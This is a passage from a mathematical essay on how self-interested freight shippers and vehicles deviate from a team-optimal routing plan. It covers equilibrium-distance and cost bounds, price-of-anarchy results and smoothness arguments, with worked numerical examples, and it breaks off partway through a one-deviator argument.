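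The second bound in the freight paper is misprinted. Xu and colleagues compare the marginal individual costs at the plan with those at the equilibrium. If these differ by less than $\eta$, their theorem puts the distance below $\kappa_F\eta$, but their proof gives $\eta/\kappa_F$. The proof is right, because doubling every cost in the model doubles both $\eta$ and $\kappa_F$ without moving the plan or the equilibrium, so the bound has to be a ratio. For the shippers, $\eta = 1$, and the proof's bound is 0.333. The theorem's bound is 3, but if costs were in units ten times larger it would be 0.03, which is less than the true distance.

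### From distance to cost

A carrier cares about money, but the distance is measured in tons, and moves of the same distance can raise the total cost by very different amounts depending on their direction. A joint move of 0.275 tons away from the shippers' plan raises the total by 0.227 in the steepest direction and by 0.076 in the flattest. In one of the sequel's simulations, a network operator tried two methods of steering vehicles towards the plan. The second left them only 6% closer to the plan than the first (0.824 away instead of 0.877), but team cost rose by 0.36 instead of 0.55.

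The four steps need only a small change to bound the cost directly. Strong convexity also implies that

$$C(u^*) \ge C(u^\Diamond) - G(u^\Diamond)^\top d + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

Rearranging this, and subtracting $F(u^\Diamond)^\top d$ as in step 4, gives

$$C(u^\Diamond) - C(u^*) \le \theta(u^\Diamond)^\top d - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|d\|^2 \le \|\theta(u^\Diamond)\|\,\|d\| - \frac{\kappa}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

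The right-hand side is largest when $\|d\| = \|\theta(u^\Diamond)\|/\kappa$, so whatever the distance is,

$$C(u^\Diamond) - C(u^*) \le \frac{\|\theta(u^\Diamond)\|^2}{2\kappa}.$$

For the two shippers this bound is 0.236, compared with a true rise of 0.116. Halving the mismatch halves the distance bound but quarters the cost bound, which is proportional to the square of the mismatch.

If the team cost is quadratic, the whole matrix $H$ can replace $\kappa$. The same argument then gives

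$$C(u^\Diamond) - C(u^*) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^\top H^{-1}\theta,$$

with $\theta$ again taken at the equilibrium. This is exact when neither solution is pressed against the edge of what the agents can choose, so that $F(u^\Diamond) = 0$ and $G(u^*) = 0$. The marginal team cost at the equilibrium is then $\theta = Hd$, and the rise is $\frac12 d^\top H d$. The shippers meet both conditions (shipper 1's planned load on the shared road is zero, but its marginal team cost there is zero too), and the formula gives 26/225, the rise of 0.116 found earlier.

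An interior equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the formula is exact. When shipper 2 has 3 tons, both shippers split their loads at equilibrium, but the plan keeps all of shipper 1's freight off the shared road, where the marginal team cost is 1. The formula gives 0.329, while the true rise is 0.162, because the formula measures the gap to a lower total that would require shipper 1 to send a negative load by the shared road. The bound with $\kappa$ is looser still, at 0.542.

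### The bound for one agent

Suppose now that agent $i$ alone leaves the plan and plays its best response $u_i'$. The others' choices are fixed, so only agent $i$'s own choice varies, and the argument for the cost bound carries over with each quantity replaced by its one-agent version:

$$C(u_i', u_{-i}^*) - C(u^*) \le \frac{\|\theta_i(u_i', u_{-i}^*)\|^2}{2\kappa_i}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s part of the mismatch and $\kappa_i$ is the curvature of the team cost in agent $i$'s choice alone. When shipper 1 leaves the plan, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\kappa_1 = 4$. The bound is 0.125, which equals the rise found earlier.

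In this example, and in the freight model whenever price equals load, the carrier can calculate the one-agent mismatch from its plan without predicting what the deviator will do. The mismatch on each road is the cost weight times the load put there by the other shippers, who keep to the plan. Shipper 2's mismatch is zero because the plan puts none of shipper 1's freight on the shared road. The bound is therefore zero, which is correct because shipper 2's self-interest would add no cost.

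The bound is looser if the plan is at an edge where the marginal team cost is nonzero. With 3 tons for shipper 2, shipper 1's best response raises the total by 0.156, while the bound is 0.281. The bound applies only to best responses. In the original example, shipper 1's equilibrium choice raises the total by 0.142, which is more than the bound of 0.125 on its best response.

### Why the bound weakens as the group grows

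For $N$ identical shippers, each with 1 ton and a private road, the mismatch of every shipper at equilibrium is $2(N-1)/(N+3)$.

| $N$ | Bound on the rise at equilibrium | True rise at equilibrium | One-agent bound | True rise from one best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 4.79 | 0.436 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 0.915 | 0.120 | 0.120 |

The bound for the whole group is too large by a factor of exactly $N+1$ because it uses the team cost's curvature in a different direction from the mismatch. All the shippers ignore the same amount of harm, so the mismatch points in the direction in which everybody adds freight to the shared road. The curvature is greatest in that direction, at $2(N+1)$. The bound uses the smallest curvature, $\kappa$, which is 2 for any $N$ and applies to swaps that leave the shared load unchanged.

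With ten shippers, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Every shipper can keep its freight on its private road at a cost of 1, so the equilibrium total cannot exceed 10. The plan costs 9.09, so the rise is at most 0.91. The formula with $H$ in place of $\kappa$ is exact here.

The bound is much better when the agents' own costs dominate the interaction between them. Suppose the two original shippers' private roads cost four times as much per ton at any load. The eigenvalues of $H$ are then 8 and 12 instead of 2 and 6, so the curvature varies much less with direction. The bound is then 0.173, and the true rise is 0.124. If no two agents used the same road, the mismatch in the freight model and the bound would both be zero.

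Changing one road's cost can increase or decrease the true rise, because it affects both the mismatch and the curvature. Quadrupling the cost of the two private roads increases the rise from 0.116 to 0.124. Quadrupling the cost of the shared road instead reduces it to 0.063, because shipper 1 then has less reason to use that road.

### Tightening the bound without new information

Two adjustments follow from the proof, which uses the mismatch only through the product $\theta^\top d$.

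We can drop any part of the mismatch $\theta$ that is at right angles to every available move. Suppose we count each shipper's loads on its two roads as separate numbers, as in the last section. The moves that keep each shipper's total fixed have a curvature of at least 1, and the mismatch still has length 0.971, so the cost bound doubles to 0.471 although nothing about the shippers has changed. But a shipper can only move freight from one road to the other, so we can keep just the part of the mismatch that lies along such moves, which brings the bound back to 0.236.

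An analyst can also multiply any agent's individual cost by a positive number before calculating the mismatch, because this changes neither the agent's behaviour nor the sign in step 2. Rescaling is useful when agents are at the boundary of their allowed choices or must split a fixed load. If every agent's cost were half the team cost, the equilibria would be exactly the team plans, but $\theta$ would be $G/2$ and the bound could be well above zero. Doubling the individual costs first reduces the mismatch to zero.

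The same device applies to the Sioux Falls simulation. In the traffic costs that Xu and colleagues specify, each vehicle responds to the sum of the *other* vehicles' flows, not to the average of all four flows, as the previous section supposed. With the sum, the weights $\alpha_i = 2$, $\beta_i = 0.6$ and $\gamma_i = 10$ match the team's marginal costs exactly, whereas with the average none of the 64 combinations of weights does. The combinations (1, 0.3, 5) and (3, 0.9, 15) are half and one and a half times these weights, so all three have the same equilibrium, which coincides with the plan.

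### How the bounds did in simulations

In the freight paper, Xu and colleagues used a network of eleven edges in which four shippers move 10, 15, 8 and 12 tons to one destination. Each shipper has two paths, and each path begins with a stretch that no other shipper uses. Moving freight between paths therefore always changes the load on private stretches, which gives the team cost the curvature that the bound needs.

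They first varied the cost weight of one long-distance edge and one short-distance edge. Raising the weight on the long-distance edge narrowed the gap in total cost between plan and equilibrium, while raising it on the short-distance edge widened the gap. The two-shipper example also shows both effects, so neither result is a general rule about long or short roads. In the edge-weight experiment, the cost gap was smaller when $\delta$ was smaller. Xu and colleagues treat this cost gap as corresponding to $\gamma\delta/(\omega s)$, but that expression bounds a distance, and a bound on cost would shrink with the square of the mismatch.

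They then set up five scenarios, with weights of 5 to 10 on the short-distance edges and 8 to 20 on the long-distance edges. In all five, the distance between the plan and the equilibrium stayed within the bound, which they report was only slightly larger.

The sequel gives numbers for four combinations of weights on the Sioux Falls network:

| Vehicles' weights $(\alpha_i, \beta_i, \gamma_i)$ | Distance from plan to equilibrium | Bound | Bound divided by distance |
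|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.9, 20) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 5.5 |
| (4, 0.9, 15) | 0.24 | 1.78 | 7.4 |
| (4, 0.6, 10) | 0.34 | 1.68 | 4.9 |
| (2, 0.45, 5) | 0.58 | 2.42 | 4.2 |

The bound is four to seven times the true distance. Xu and colleagues consider it informative because larger distances generally have larger bounds. But the bounds for the two middle cases are in the wrong order, so a planner who used them to choose between those cases would choose the worse one.

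The published bounds are also much smaller than those the formula gives when the weights are used directly. In the first row, the vehicles' linear weight is 20 and the team's is 10, so the mismatch is at least 10 in size on each of 31 arcs for each of four vehicles, and its total length is at least 111. The curvature of the team cost is at most 5.8 in any direction, so the formula gives a bound of at least 19, but the published bound is 0.93. The published figures must use a narrower measure of the mismatch, perhaps one that leaves out the parts that rerouting cannot affect. The table is therefore weak evidence about how the simple formula performs on a real network.

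### When there are several optima or equilibria

In the freight network with many team optima, the team cost is flat in any direction in which shippers exchange places, so $\kappa = 0$ and the bound that divides by $\kappa$ gives no information.

The version that divides by $\kappa_F$ can still work, because shippers who pay for their own freight care how they split it even if the team does not. Xu and colleagues use it to bound the *Hausdorff distance* between the set of team optima and the equilibrium, which is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. In the earlier example with two public roads and two shippers of 1 ton each, $\kappa_F = 2$ and $\eta = 1.414$, so the bound is 0.707. This is exactly the distance from the equilibrium, where both shippers split their loads, to the furthest optimum, where each shipper has a road to itself. But the equilibrium is itself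 an optimum, so the rise in cost is zero, and a large Hausdorff distance therefore doesn't show that self-interest raises the cost.

Ordinary convexity is enough for a cost bound. Leaving out the term with $\kappa$ in the derivation above gives

$$C(u^\Diamond) - C(u^*) \le \theta(u^\Diamond)^\top d \le D\,\|\theta(u^\Diamond)\|,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two joint choices. With the two public roads the mismatch at equilibrium is zero, so the bound correctly gives zero. It is usually weaker than the bound with $\kappa$ when the mismatch is small, because it shrinks only in proportion to the mismatch.

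A similar bound holds for the distance to the *nearest* optimum when marginal costs are linear, as they are when costs are quadratic. Luo and Tseng (1992), in *Error Bound and Convergence Analysis of Matrix Splitting Algorithms*, proved for variational inequalities of this kind that, if a point is close enough to the set of solutions, its distance to that set is at most a constant times a *residual*, which measures how far one step down the marginal costs moves the point. At an equilibrium this residual is at most $\|\theta\|$, so the distance to the nearest optimum is still at most proportional to the mismatch. However, the constant is no longer $1/\kappa$, and the result covers only equilibria that are already near an optimum.

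Games with several equilibria raise a different difficulty. In the sequel, Xu and colleagues measure the mismatch as the Hausdorff distance between the set of marginal team costs at all the equilibria and the set of marginal individual costs there. These two sets can be identical even when their matching members come from different equilibria. For example, suppose two agents choose numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1, with individual costs $C_1 = u_1(1-2u_2)$ and $C_2 = u_2(1-2u_1)$ and team cost $(u_1 - \frac12)^2 + (u_2-\frac12)^2$.

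| Equilibrium | Marginal individual costs | Marginal team costs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The two columns contain the same three pairs, so the distance between the sets is zero and the theorem as printed would imply that every equilibrium is optimal. Only the middle equilibrium is optimal, and the other two are 0.707 from the plan and cost 0.5 more. The four-step proof still holds if the analyst applies it to one equilibrium at a time. At (0, 0) the mismatch is $(-2, -2)$, the distance bound is 1.41 and the cost bound is 2.

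### Sensitivity analysis of variational inequalities

The method draws on the theory of variational inequalities, which Nagurney (2017), in *Variational Inequality Theory*, traces to work by Hartman and Stampacchia in 1966 on partial differential equations. These inequalities entered the study of networks in 1980, when Stella Dafermos recognised that Michael Smith's conditions for traffic equilibrium had the same form. The equilibrium solves the inequality with $F$ and the team plan solves it with $G$, so self-interest moves the agents as far as the solution moves when $F$ replaces $G$. Xu and colleagues take existence results and optimality conditions from the standard reference work, Francisco Facchinei and Jong-Shi Pang's *Finite-Dimensional Variational Inequalities and Complementarity Problems* (2003).

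Sensitivity analysis can estimate the shift instead of bounding it. Dafermos (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Variational Inequalities*, derived conditions under which a solution is locally unique and varies continuously, or even differentiably, with a parameter of the problem. For the shippers, let $t$ be the share of the harm to the other that each shipper counts as its own, so that the marginal costs are $F + t\theta$. The solution is the equilibrium at $t = 0$ and the plan at $t = 1$. The rate of change at $t = 0$ is $(-0.231, -0.009)$, so a straight-line estimate of the plan is $(0.036, 0.924)$. The true plan is $(0, 1)$. The estimate captures most of shipper 1's large reduction, but it has the wrong sign for shipper 2's small change, because shipper 2's incentives depend on how far shipper 1 has moved. The estimate has no guaranteed accuracy, whereas the bound with $\kappa$ always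 holds but may be far too large.

Later results address complications common to routing models. *Sensitivity Analysis for Variational Inequalities* covers changes in the set of available choices, such as a road closure, as well as changes in the function. It shows that, under suitable conditions, the solutions near a given one move at most in proportion to the change. Loads that must add up to fixed totals form *polyhedral* sets, meaning sets with flat sides. *Sensitivity Analysis for Variational Inequalities Defined on Polyhedral Sets* extends the idea of a derivative to whole sets of solutions, so it applies even when the solution isn't unique. The traffic equilibrium problem generally fails the uniqueness conditions of the older methods, so *Sensitivity Analysis for Equilibrium Network Flow* constructs an equivalent restricted problem that has a unique solution and applies the older methods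 to that.

Curvature can also be zero at a single point while the optimum stays unique. *Shape optimisation for a class of semilinear variational inequalities* (2016) replaces the square in the definition of $\kappa$ with a power $p$ and proves that a change of size $t$ in the function moves the solution by at most a constant times $t^{1/(p-1)}$. This bound is proportional to $t$ when $p = 2$ but to its cube root when $p = 4$, so a very small mismatch can move the solution much further. For example, if an agent's team cost is $x^4$ and its marginal individual cost is 0.004 below the marginal team cost, it chooses $x = 0.1$ instead of 0. With $\kappa = 2$, the same mismatch would move it by at most 0.002. The larger move raises the team cost by only 0.0001, because the team cost is so flat near 0. Under the standard delay formula for road traffic, total delay on a road is the sum of a linear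 term and a fifth-power term in traffic, so its curvature is also zero when the road is empty.

The same four-step proof appears in work on players whose decisions change the data they learn from. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) bounds how far the equilibrium moves when the decisions that generated the data change. The equilibrium moves by at most the change in decisions times a factor, which is a measure of how strongly the data affect marginal costs divided by the strong monotonicity constant. If this factor is below 1, each round of relearning moves the players less than the round before, and their decisions converge.

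*Distributed control and game design* (2019) compares Nash equilibria with *Wardrop* equilibria, in which each agent ignores its own effect on the total load. In a game with $M$ agents, an agent at a Wardrop equilibrium can gain at most a constant divided by $M$ by changing its choice alone. That result does not bound the distance between the two kinds of equilibrium, since an agent with almost nothing to gain may still be far from its best choice if its cost is nearly flat. A distance bound again needs strong monotonicity, with a constant that can depend on $M$. For the identical shippers, the constant for the team cost stays at 2 while the mismatch grows with the number of agents, which is why the bound for a hundred of them is so poor.

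## Worst-case ratios when only the type of game is known

The bounds in the previous section depend on the agents' marginal costs at the equilibrium or at the plan. A regulator that sets one rule for many freight networks doesn't have these, but it may know what type of game the shippers play, for example that every road's price is *affine*, meaning a fixed charge plus an amount proportional to the load. That can be enough to bound the *price of anarchy*, the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total.

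Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this ratio in *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), under the name "coordination ratio", to measure how much performance the Internet loses because no authority coordinates its users. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst one because, without such an authority, nobody steers the agents towards a good equilibrium.

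In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest example, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each picks a link at random with equal odds, neither can do better by changing its odds. Half the time both pick the same link, which then carries 2 units, and otherwise each link carries 1. The group's cost is the load on the busiest link, so the average cost is 1.5, while the optimum is 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost never exceeds 3/2 on two identical links, however many agents there are.

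Most later work uses the sum of the agents' costs instead, as the two-shipper example does. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed the inefficiency of selfish routing in 1920. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes a fraction of an hour equal to the share of drivers on it. At equilibrium everybody takes the second road and spends an hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes, so the ratio is 4/3. The Braess paradox can produce the same ratio. In a version from Hoefer's *Prices of Anarchy and Stability*, the equilibrium cost is 2 with an extra fast connection and 1.5 without it.

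The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It differs from the price of anarchy only when a game has several equilibria. In the earlier example where two agents each choose A or B, the equilibria cost 1 and 2, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2. The shippers' game has only one equilibrium, with a total of 3.116 compared with 3 under the plan, so both ratios are 1.039.

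### The smoothness argument

Many proofs of worst-case ratios follow the same pattern, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a smoothness argument. Imagine that the agents are at an equilibrium $u^\Diamond$ and that each one considers moving alone to its part of the optimum $u^*$. Add up what each agent would pay after its own move. The game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-*smooth* if this sum is always limited as follows:

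$$\sum_i C_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^\Diamond) \le \lambda\, C(u^*) + \mu\, C(u^\Diamond).$$

Roughgarden's definition requires the inequality for every pair of joint choices, not just for an equilibrium and an optimum. If the individual costs add up to the total and $\mu$ is less than 1, then

$$C(u^\Diamond) = \sum_i C_i(u^\Diamond) \le \sum_i C_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^\Diamond) \le \lambda\, C(u^*) + \mu\, C(u^\Diamond).$$

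The first inequality holds because no agent can lower its own cost by moving alone from an equilibrium. Rearranging gives $C(u^\Diamond)/C(u^*) \le \lambda/(1-\mu)$.

Shipper 1's cost would rise from 0.858 to 1 if it alone returned to its part of the plan, and shipper 2's would rise from 2.258 to 2.267 if it alone did so. These two costs add up to 3.267, slightly more than the equilibrium total of 3.116.

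The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, to rule out gains from these particular moves. The smoothness inequality also holds away from equilibrium, so the same ratio bounds the average cost of some kinds of repeated play that never converge. The next section covers these.

### Agents that each take one route

Suppose each agent sends one unit of traffic along a single route, and every road has an affine price $ax + b$ at load $x$. Take a road that $x$ agents use at equilibrium and $y$ agents use at the optimum. If one agent moves to this road, the road has at most $x + 1$ users, so the $y$ agents whose optimal routes include it would pay at most $y(a(x+1) + b)$ for it in total if each moved alone.

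Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed that for all non-negative whole numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 x^2.$$

Multiplying by $a$, adding the fixed charges and summing over the roads shows that the game is smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $(5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2$. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved this bound and showed that it cannot be lowered (*The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, 2005). Baruch Awerbuch, Yossi Azar and Amir Epstein proved it independently, and found that the bound rises to 2.618 if the agents have different amounts of traffic.

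A game with three agents reaches the ratio 5/2. It has six roads, $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3$, and the price of each road is its number of users. Each agent can take a short route, its own $P$ and $Q$ roads, or a long route, the other two agents' $P$ roads and the next agent's $Q$ road (agent 1 follows agent 3). If all three take short routes, each pays 2 and the total is 6. If all three take long routes, every $P$ road has two users and every $Q$ road has one, so each agent pays 5 and the total is 15. An agent that switched alone to its short route would share its $P$ road with two others and its $Q$ road with one. It would still pay 5, so the long routes are an equilibrium.

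This equilibrium is precarious because every agent is indifferent between staying and switching. If agent 1 switches, agent 2 can cut its cost from 5 to 3 by switching too, and the group soon reaches the optimum. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any game that reaches the worst ratio for its class, with or without certain kinds of toll, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium route and its optimal one.

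Hill and colleagues also show that the worst possible ratio falls as the agents' preference for their equilibrium routes grows. They measure this preference by the *stability margin* $S$, the total amount the agents would lose if each moved alone to its route in the optimum, divided by the total equilibrium cost. Without tolls, the sum of hypothetical costs is $(1+S)\,C(u^\Diamond)$, so the smoothness proof gives a ratio of at most $5/(2+3S)$, which is 2.5 at $S = 0$ and 2.17 at $S = 0.1$. Hill and colleagues calculate their own bound with a linear program, and for some values of $S$ it is lower than the bound from the best earlier formula.

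The bound of 5/2 holds for networks of any size. If all $n$ agents travel between the same two points, the ratio is at most $(5n-2)/(2n+1)$, and *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing* shows that some networks reach this bound. The bound is 1.6 for two agents and 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2 as $n$ grows.

Adding agents does not always worsen the ratio, though. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) considers sequences of games in which each agent's influence on the others shrinks as the number of agents grows. With affine prices, the worst ratio then falls to Pigou's 4/3, and its excess over 4/3 shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The ratio stays high only if, as in the three-agent game, each road has so few users that one more noticeably changes its price.

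### Agents that split their freight

The two shippers can divide their loads between roads, so their case needs a different version of the argument. We let each agent take a small step toward its part of the optimum, rather than move all the way there, and extrapolate the resulting change in cost linearly. By the variational inequality, the extrapolated cost is at least the agent's equilibrium cost. This is also step 2 of the distance bound in the previous section.

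Let agent $i$ have $x_i$ tons on a road at equilibrium and $y_i$ at the optimum, with totals $x$ and $y$. Adding up the agents' extended costs for this road gives

$$y(ax+b) + a\sum_i x_i(y_i - x_i).$$

The last sum is the effect of the agents' own loads on the price they pay. Each term is at most $y_i^2/4$, so the sum is at most $y^2/4$. The following table compares this bound with those for the other types of agent. A road's slope $a$ multiplies both sides of each inequality, so it cancels.

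| Who controls the freight | Inequality for each road | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many tiny senders | $xy \le y^2 + \frac14 x^2$ | 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 |
| Agents that split their loads | $xy + \frac14 y^2 \le y^2 + \frac13 x^2$ | 1 | 1/3 | 3/2 |
| Agents of equal size that each take one route | $xy + y \le \frac53 y^2 + \frac13 x^2$ | 5/3 | 1/3 | 5/2 |

The inequalities differ only in the term that an agent's own effect on the price adds to $xy$. A tiny sender has no effect on the price, so this term is zero.

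Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, proved the limit of 3/2 for freight companies that split their loads. For $K$ companies, they lower it to

$$\frac{3K+1}{2K+2}.$$

The worst-case ratio is 1 for a single company, 7/6 for two, 4/3 for five and 1.41 for ten. With few companies, much of the traffic on a shared road belongs to a company that bears a large part of the congestion it causes.

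The two-shipper ratio of 1.039 is well below the limit of 7/6, and the amounts of freight do not explain the difference. If shipper 1 keeps its 1 ton, the ratio peaks at only 1.042, when shipper 2 has about 2.3 tons. A very similar example from Cominetti and colleagues has loads of 2 and 3 tons and a second private road that costs twice as much. Self-interest raises its total cost from 10 to 10.48.

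In both examples the loss arises only because the shippers are large. If many tiny senders owned the freight instead, the equilibrium would match the plan. Each sender would ignore the congestion it causes on every road, which favours no road when price is proportional to load. A large shipper takes into account all the congestion it causes on its private road but only part of what it causes on the shared road, so it overuses the shared road.

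A large shipper can also raise the total cost when some roads have fixed prices. In another example from Cominetti and colleagues, one large shipper has 1 ton to send, and many small shippers have 1 ton between them. Both can use a common road whose price per ton equals its load. The small shippers can also use a road with a fixed price of 1.9, and the large shipper can use one with a fixed price of 2.8. At equilibrium, all the small shippers use the common road, and the large one sends 0.9 tons there. The total cost is 3.89, which is 1.341 times the optimum of 2.9. If many small shippers controlled the large shipper's ton instead, the total would be 3.8.

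The large shipper holds back 0.1 tons to keep down the price of the rest of its freight, and tiny shippers fill the space it leaves. It pays 1.99, but would pay only 1.9 if its freight belonged to tiny shippers. This example disproved the claim, made in two earlier papers, that the worst ratio for large shippers could not exceed the 4/3 limit for tiny ones.

In *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015) determined the worst ratio for each class of road costs when agents split their loads. If every price is proportional to load, with no fixed charge, $\mu$ can be 0.414 and $\lambda$ can be 0.854, which lowers the limit to 1.457. With fixed charges, $\lambda$ must be at least 1, so the limit for affine prices stays at 3/2.

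To see that 3/2 cannot be lowered, suppose there are many large shippers with 1 ton each. Each has its own chain of three roads, whose price per ton equals their load in tons, and many detours made of four roads from other shippers' chains. For each large shipper, tiny senders also ship 1 ton in total, and each can use any single road in the chains or a road with a fixed price of 1.5 per ton. If every large shipper uses its own chain and the tiny senders use the fixed-price road, the total cost per large shipper is $3 + 1.5 = 4.5$. At equilibrium, each large shipper keeps half a ton on its own chain and spreads the other half thinly over the detours, while the tiny senders all use the chains, so every chain road carries 1.5 tons. Adding a little freight would cost a large shipper 6 per ton on its own chain ($3 \times 2$) and 6 on a detour ($4 \times 1.5$), so it has no reason to change. The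 total cost per large shipper is then $3 \times 1.5^2 = 6.75$, which is 3/2 times 4.5. The ratio approaches this value as the number of large shippers grows.

The limits are tighter if all companies send freight between the same two points. For affine prices, Cominetti and colleagues show that the ratio is then at most $(4-H)/(3-H)$, where $H$ is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Competition authorities use this index to measure market concentration. It is near 0 for many small companies and 1 for a monopoly. The limit is loose for concentrated markets, because it gives 3/2 for a monopoly, which always chooses the optimum and so has a ratio of 1. If the companies are also the same size, the equilibrium never costs more than it would with tiny senders, and it becomes less efficient as the same freight is divided among more companies.

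All of these limits assume that the individual costs add up to the team cost. Roughgarden notes that the argument still works if the team cost is at most their sum, but the hypothetical costs must also satisfy the smoothness inequality with the team cost on the right. That inequality can fail if the shippers pay charges that the carrier's total leaves out. Suppose the shared road in the two-shipper example has a fixed charge of 5 per ton, which the carrier doesn't count. Then neither shipper uses the road, and the team cost is $1 + 4 = 5$. This is 1.67 times the plan's cost, which is above the limit of 7/6 for two shippers and even above 3/2.

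### Steeper costs and changing demand

The worst-case ratio grows quickly as prices rise more steeply with load. The table gives this ratio when a road's price is a polynomial in its load with no negative coefficients.

| Highest power of load in the price | Many tiny senders | Agents that split their loads | Agents of equal size that each take one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
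| 2 | 1.63 | 2.55 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 5.06 | 41.5 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 11.1 | 268 |

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives exact formulas for tiny senders, such as $3\sqrt3/(3\sqrt3-2)$ when the highest power $d$ is 2. For agents that split their loads, the ratio is $\left((1+\sqrt{d+1})/2\right)^{d+1}$ when $d$ is at least 2. Cominetti and colleagues had earlier found upper bounds of 2.56 for $d=2$ and 7.83 for $d=3$, but their method gave no bound for $d=4$. The last column follows from a formula by Sebastian Aland and colleagues.

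When each sender controls a negligible share of the traffic, the worst ratio depends only on the kinds of travel-time function the roads have, not on the road layout. *Selfishness need not be bad* (2017) recounts Tim Roughgarden's proof of this. Pigou's two roads are the worst network if the travel time on the congestible road is $x^d$ instead of $x$. At equilibrium everybody still uses that road, and the trip takes 1. When $d = 4$, the optimum moves a third of the drivers to the fixed-time road, which cuts the travel time on the congestible road from 1 to 0.2 and the average travel time to 0.465. As $d$ grows, the optimum needs to move fewer drivers, so the ratio rises without limit.

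For a given network, the ratio also depends on how much traffic there is. Suppose $r$ units of traffic use Pigou's original roads:

- If $r$ is at most 0.5, everybody uses the congestible road under the optimal plan as well as at equilibrium, so the ratio is 1.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the optimal plan moves some traffic to the other road, but drivers stay where they are. The ratio is $r^2/(r - 0.25)$, which rises to 4/3 at $r = 1$.
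- Above 1, the extra drivers use the other road at equilibrium too. The ratio is $r/(r-0.25)$, which falls to 1.14 at $r = 2$ and 1.03 at $r = 10$.

Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove that when costs are affine and each sender controls a negligible share of the traffic, the ratio always peaks at a level of demand where the set of routes in use changes. Finding the peak therefore only requires checking those levels, although their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026) studies the ratio when several demands can vary separately.

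Multiplying both shippers' loads by the same number does not change the ratio, because every cost grows with the square of that number. Self-interest raises the carrier's total cost to 3.116, which is what the plan would cost if both loads were 1.9% larger.

### Ratios in real road networks

Worst-case ratios are much higher than those calculated for real cities. The limit for the standard delay formula with a fourth power is 2.15, while the saving of about 9% that Jahn and colleagues computed for the Neukölln district of Berlin corresponds to a ratio of about 1.10. In 2008, Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong simulated traffic in Boston, New York and London and found that selfish drivers could take up to about 30% longer than necessary at some traffic levels. These studies used real road maps but calculated the traffic, so their figures describe equilibria that actual drivers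 may not reach.

The ratio also depends on how the analyst adds up people's costs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) calculates it for Zurich, using a network of 188 nodes and 525 edges with 14,178 trips. Even without tolls, the ratio changes with how comparable the costs of different groups of drivers are assumed to be. As tolls increase, the ratio tends to rise before it falls, and the toll at which it peaks depends on the same assumption.

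Adding 3 units of loading costs that don't depend on the routes has a similar effect in the two-shipper example. The ratio falls from 1.039 to 1.019, although self-interest still raises the carrier's cost by 0.116. The ratio can also be close to 1 when self-interest loses most of the benefit of cooperation, as with the 100 identical shippers, whose ratio is only 1.009.

### A plan with one deviator

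None of these limits covers a team in which one agent leaves the plan while the others keep to it, because that joint choice is usually not an equilibrium. When only shipper 1 leaves the plan, the ratio is 1.042 or 1.047, depending on what it chooses, compared with 1.039 at the equilibrium.

There appears to be no published worst-case ratio for one selfish agent among agents that keep to the plan. The closest results answer other questions. For games in which each agent takes one route, Apt and Schäfer study how tempted a single player is to leave the optimum, not how much damage leaving does. If prices are affine with whole-number coefficients, they show that the selfishness level, their measure of this temptation, is at most $\frac12(L\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min} - 1)$, or zero if this is negative. Here $L$ is the largest number of roads in any route, and $\Delta_{\max}$ and $\Delta_{\min}$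 are the highest and lowest prices of a road with one user. This bound grows with the range of prices, while the price of anarchy never exceeds 5/2.

*Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) compares selfish agents with loyal agents, which each minimise the total cost on their own. For affine prices and one route per agent, the worst ratio is 2.5 if the agents are selfish and 3 if they are loyal. Loyal agents can get stuck at a person-by-person optimum, as in the three-agent game above. The total cost there is 15 when all three agents take their long routes, and it rises to 16 if only one switches to its short route.

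For affine prices, a short argument shows that the damage from one deviator is limited. Suppose the deviator does not raise its own cost by deviating. Let $f$ be its load on a road after it deviates, $z$ the others' load on that road, and $a$ the slope of the road's price.

1. The deviator adds at most $af$ to the price that the others pay for $z$ tons, so their combined cost rises by at most the sum of $afz$ over all roads. The deviator's own cost doesn't rise, so this also limits the rise in the total.
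2. Under the plan, the deviator paid at least as much as it pays now, which is at least the sum of $af(f+z)$. The others paid at least the sum of $az^2$.
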